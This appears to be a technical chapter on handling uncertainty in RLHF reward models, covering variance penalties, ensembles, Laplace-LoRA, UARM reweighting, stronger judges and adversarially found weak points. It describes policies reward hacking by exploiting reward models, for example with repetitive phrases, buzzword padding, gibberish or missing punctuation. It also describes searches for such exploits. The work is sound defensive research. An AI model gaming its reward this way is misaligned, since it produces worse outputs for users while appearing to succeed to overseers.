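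The risk-averse robot entered lava less often than the literal one. It still did so with only 50 raw sensor features and no lava indicator, as long as the designer's reward was a linear function of those features. When the designer built the reward on a terrain classifier instead, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because otherwise its choice can depend on how a feature is coded. Suppose two sampled settings give the termination clause weights of 1 and −1, and the feature is 1 for summaries that mention the clause and 0 for those that don't. Mentioning it has a worst case of −1 and omitting it has a worst case of 0, so the planner omits it. If the feature were 1 for omission instead, the planner would mention it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the starting state, the average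 features on the training maps, and the other available paths as reference points. The training average did best, probably because the test maps were so similar. For a language model, the natural reference is the starting policy's response to the same prompt, so any penalty should depend on the uncertainty in the reward difference between the two responses.

The main drawback of avoiding unknown terrain is that the robot also avoids a pot of gold that nobody mentioned in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the key to solving this to be asking the designer further questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same posterior and requires only a prior over true rewards and a feasible approximation to the posterior. A reward model with a Bayesian linear head provides both.

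### Deriving a penalty

For language models, developers usually use a formula to lower the reward instead of planning for the worst case. Hahami and colleagues derive such a formula from the standard RLHF objective, which maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy. If the reward $r$ is known, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward instead has a distribution $p$, one needs a single number $\tilde r$ to use in place of $r$.

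Imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ for each nat of divergence:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, where $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. The adversary shifts probability towards low rewards. Since $\log(Q^*/p) = -r/\beta - \log C$, the divergence term equals $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r] - \beta\log C$. Its first part cancels the expected reward, leaving

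$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation is $\exp(-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, so

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Three common ways of combining an ensemble's predictions follow from this. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary changes the probabilities less and less, so $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest prediction, so $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. If the predictions are Gaussian, $\tilde r$ is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

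Suppose ten ensemble members compare a new lease summary with the starting policy's summary. Eight predict that the new summary's reward is higher by 2, and two predict that it is lower by 2. The predicted differences have a mean of 1.2, a variance of 2.56 and a minimum of −2.

| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
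| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

At $\beta = 1$, the Gaussian formula is too lenient because it does not account for how far the two dissenting members are from the rest. At $\beta = 0.1$, its value falls far below the lowest prediction, which no distribution over the ten predictions could give. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few members give poor estimates of the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance.

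Subtracting a term for uncertainty is a choice too. Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula that treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal and averages it over the uncertain reward. In the Gaussian case this gives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty raises the reward. If the posterior were exactly right, picking the response with the highest posterior mean would give the best true reward on average, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. A penalty is therefore best understood as protection against a wrong posterior, or as a way to avoid rare large losses in exchange for a lower average reward.

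### A penalty on variance is not a penalty on extrapolation

The formula uses the posterior variance, which doesn't show how much of the uncertainty the training data removed. The table gives the penalty $v_n/(2\beta)$ in the two-feature example with $\beta = 1$, first with the usual prior variance of 1 and then with a prior variance of 100. The gains are for the usual prior.

| Feature difference | Information gain (nats) | Penalty, prior variance 1 | Penalty, prior variance 100 |
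|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.20 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| (3, 0) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.02 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 50 |

With the usual prior, $(0,0.2)$ has the smallest penalty, even though no comparison involved the termination clause. A penalty of 0.02 would do little to prevent a serious mistake if the clause matters more than the prior implies.

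The last column shows that changing the prior barely affects the penalties for $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$, because the comparisons determine them, but multiplies the penalties for $(0,1)$ and $(0,0.2)$ by 100. When the gain is near zero, the developer has in effect chosen the size of the penalty by choosing the prior. A variance penalty therefore suits predictions like $(3,0)$, where the data inform the estimate but the possible error is still large. For a prior-driven prediction, it makes sense to recompute the penalty under a much broader prior. If the penalty is still negligible, the input can pass. Otherwise the developer needs information from another source, or should decide without the score.

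### Experiments with ensemble penalties

The early evidence for penalties comes from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained much smaller reward models on its labels for responses to 46,000 prompts. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in random seed. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They optimised a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, either by best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 candidates or by 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

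In best-of-n selection, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation in both cases, while averaging prevented it only with clean labels. All three rules achieved similar gains with clean labels, so pooling several models probably accounted for most of the improvement, and pessimism mattered more when the labels were noisy.

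In PPO, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation, but neither eliminated it alone. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without notably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which hurt performance significantly. With noisy labels, disagreement among the ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold while the policy maximised the mean reward, but only by about 20 percent under a variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$, which fits the intended mechanism. In practice, $\lambda$ still needs tuning. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the formula of Hahami and colleagues would set $\lambda$ to 50, which is 500 times the value above. They tie the two coefficients only for simplicity and suggest that a freely tuned $\lambda$ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances.

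None of these rules can correct an error that every ensemble member makes. Yang and colleagues describe a study by Eisenstein and others, which found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately reduced reward hacking, but that a policy could still overoptimise all the members at once. According to Hahami and colleagues, the same study found that taking the minimum of the members' scores can do worse than averaging them when the ensemble is small or its members are correlated.

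If each ensemble member's error has a variance of 1, and 0.9 of that comes from an error all members share, their disagreement reflects only the remaining 0.1. A variance penalty is then a tenth of what it should be. The lowest of five predictions is on average 0.37 below the members' expected prediction, compared with 1.16 if their errors were independent. Adding members would make the estimate of the 0.1 more precise, but their disagreement would still not include the shared 0.9.

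A posterior for one model can include uncertainty that disagreement between copies of the model would miss. In 2024 Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace-LoRA reward model on 1,000 prompts with 12,500 candidate responses each, again with a 7-billion-parameter gold standard. They wanted to prevent failures like that of one heavily overoptimised policy. When asked to name a company that gives back to the community, it produced a long run of phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The small reward model scored this response 7.1, while the gold standard scored it −0.9.

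One paper tested subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from each predicted reward. With the unpenalized reward, the gold score eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. Both penalties helped considerably, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better when there were fewer candidates. An ensemble also beat the single model by a wide margin, and applying the Laplace penalty to every member improved the results further. The paper's conclusion extends the claim to RLHF, but its results cover only best-of-n selection.

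The combined method treats the members' posteriors as independent, which is a poor assumption for extrapolation. If five models each have a variance of 1 for the weight on the termination clause, the formula gives their average a variance of 0.2. But none of the five was trained on a comparison involving the clause, so averaging them adds no information about what tenants think of it. Computing the gain against the original prior variance of 1 would give 0.80 nats with no data.

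### Reweighting and removing responses

Newer training methods compare several responses to the same prompt. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy generates a group of responses, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Pan and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong with a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer gets a reward of 8, and a padded answer full of buzzwords gets 20. The group mean is 9, so the useful answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66.

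Their method, uncertainty-aware reward modelling (UARM), predicts an interval for each reward and converts its width into a noise variance $s_i^2$. It subtracts the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate the variance of real quality, $S^2$. The advantage becomes

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{S^2}{S^2+s_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{S}.$$

Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three answers in the group have 1 each. The padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, so it has much less influence. But the useful answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22. It stays negative because the formula still subtracts the ordinary group mean, which the padded answer has pulled up, and the weight can shrink an advantage but not change its sign.

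In this case, removing the padded answer from the group before computing the mean works better. The useful answer's advantage then becomes about +1.2. A large penalty teaches the policy to avoid responses of the flagged kind, whereas removal gives it no direct signal about them, so removal is better when those responses could as easily be good as bad. If most responses are flagged, though, removal leaves the policy little to learn from. In best-of-n selection, the equivalent is to skip flagged candidates and return the best of the rest, or the starting policy's usual response if none remain.

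Pan and colleagues tested the intervals on three datasets of rated responses. They measured the squared error on the half of the test set with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, random half | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

UARM was best on all three, though narrowly on the first two. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that it reduces reward hacking, but their experiments cover only prediction on fixed datasets, and they leave broader tests during policy training to future work. The interval's width comes from the spread of ratings that the network predicts, so it is a learned variance and need not grow on unfamiliar text. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during policy training may make it less reliable.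 The conversion from width to noise also seems too cautious. A Gaussian interval extends $z$ standard deviations on each side, so its width is $2z$ standard deviations, but the formula divides the width by $z$ alone, which makes the noise variance four times too large.

### Asking a stronger judge

A stronger language model can sometimes supply the missing information, as one did when Xu, Lu and colleagues sent it uncertain pairs.

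The invented test set of 750 news pairs and 250 lease pairs shows why sending flagged pairs to a judge can work better than sending random ones. The reward model ranks 90 percent of the news pairs and half of the lease pairs correctly. If the judge is right on 90 percent of news pairs and 80 percent of lease pairs, sending it every lease pair raises overall accuracy from 80 to 87.5 percent. Sending it 250 random pairs raises accuracy to only 81.9 percent on average, because about three quarters of those pairs are news pairs, on which the judge is no more accurate than the reward model.

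The judge therefore has to be more accurate than the reward model on the flagged inputs in particular, which a developer can check with a small labelled sample from the flagged topic. The judge should also receive any information the reward model lacked, such as the lease itself. A judge with similar training data may share the reward model's mistakes, and its agreement would then be weak evidence that the score is right.

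The cost of calling the judge can grow during policy training. A threshold that flags 5 percent of familiar pairs may flag most pairs once the policy starts producing a new kind of text, so the number of calls rises just when the reward model is least useful. The judge's verdict also has to be converted into a reward. If the reward model provides no information about a pair and the verdict gives one response a preference probability of 0.8, the reward gap between the two responses under the Bradley-Terry model is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. Setting the gap to 10 or 20 to make the verdict decisive would give the policy a new incentive to produce responses that fool the judge.

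### Training on responses that split an ensemble

Developers can search for a reward model's weak points before a policy finds them. Bukharin and colleagues used their attacking policy to generate responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored low. To repair the first model, they kept only the responses that it scored above average and for which the two models' scores differed by an unusually large amount. Each became the rejected response in a new training pair, and an ordinary response with an above-average score became the preferred one. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, retrained the model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

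The search found that a model with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, one with 70 billion accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and one with 340 billion rewarded text without punctuation. Human annotators agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 100, 83 and 79 percent of sampled pairs, respectively.

Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. In experiments with a gold-standard reward, their best performance rose only slightly, so the main benefit was longer stable training. The training curves were also more stable than with an ensemble's mean, or with its mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The method took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute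 to a lack of variety among the attacks. They also note that the method misses responses that all the reward models overrate.

The method labels the new pairs without human annotators, by assuming that a response is bad if the models disagree about it and one of them scores it very low. The annotators' verdicts support this assumption for extreme attacks, but it would be a poor rule for ordinary flagged inputs. Suppose a developer adds 40 artificial comparisons to the two-feature example and always marks the summary with the termination clause as worse. The weight on the clause falls to −2.65, and the gain for $(0,1)$ rises from 0 to 0.62 nats. The prediction would then pass the check as supported by data, although no tenant ever expressed a view. Developers who train on artificial pairs should also compute the gain from the human comparisons alone.

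### Collecting labels

Only new human comparisons can show whether an unfamiliar property is good or bad without relying on another model. But they are slow, so they suit flags that recur across many inputs and matter enough to justify the wait. In the meantime, the developer can remove the flagged responses from training or use a judge.

The comparisons should concern the property behind the flag. Suppose the flagged gap has feature difference $d$ and an annotator compares a pair with difference $q$. If the logistic weight of the comparison is $w$, the label reduces the variance of the flagged gap by

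$$\frac{w\,(d^\top\Sigma_n q)^2}{1+w\,q^\top\Sigma_n q}.$$

When $(0,1)$ is flagged with a variance of 1, labeling another $(0,1)$ pair reduces that variance by 0.20, and labeling a $(1,1)$ pair reduces it by almost as much. Labeling a $(3,0)$ pair does not reduce it. Yet a rule that selects the most informative label overall would rate $(3,0)$ nearly as highly as $(0,1)$. This may affect how to interpret the experiment in which Gleave and Irving's ensembles chose labels no better than chance. Gleave and Irving wanted a better model across the whole dataset, whereas a developer handling a flag wants to reduce the variance for that input.

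The number of labels needed depends on whether the annotators agree. Raising the gain for $(0,1)$ from zero to 0.6 nats takes 10 labels if annotators split evenly, but about 34 if they all agree. However, unanimous annotators establish the direction of the preference much sooner. After 10 identical labels, the mean is already 2.5 posterior standard deviations from zero, so a developer who only needs to rank responses could stop there.

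Methods such as Zhou and Biyik's filter have reduced the computation needed to choose each question based on previous answers, at least for small networks. Updating the posterior after each label is also quick with a linear head on stored features.

Sending flagged responses to annotators as they arise can waste most of their effort. A label for a pair that differs by $(0,0.2)$ adds only 0.01 to the precision of the weight on the clause, compared with 0.25 for a pair that differs by $(0,1)$, so it would take 1,000 labels of the first kind to match the information in 40 of the second. A better approach is to identify the property the flagged pairs share and write new pairs that differ in it clearly, such as two summaries of the same lease, one with the termination clause and one without.
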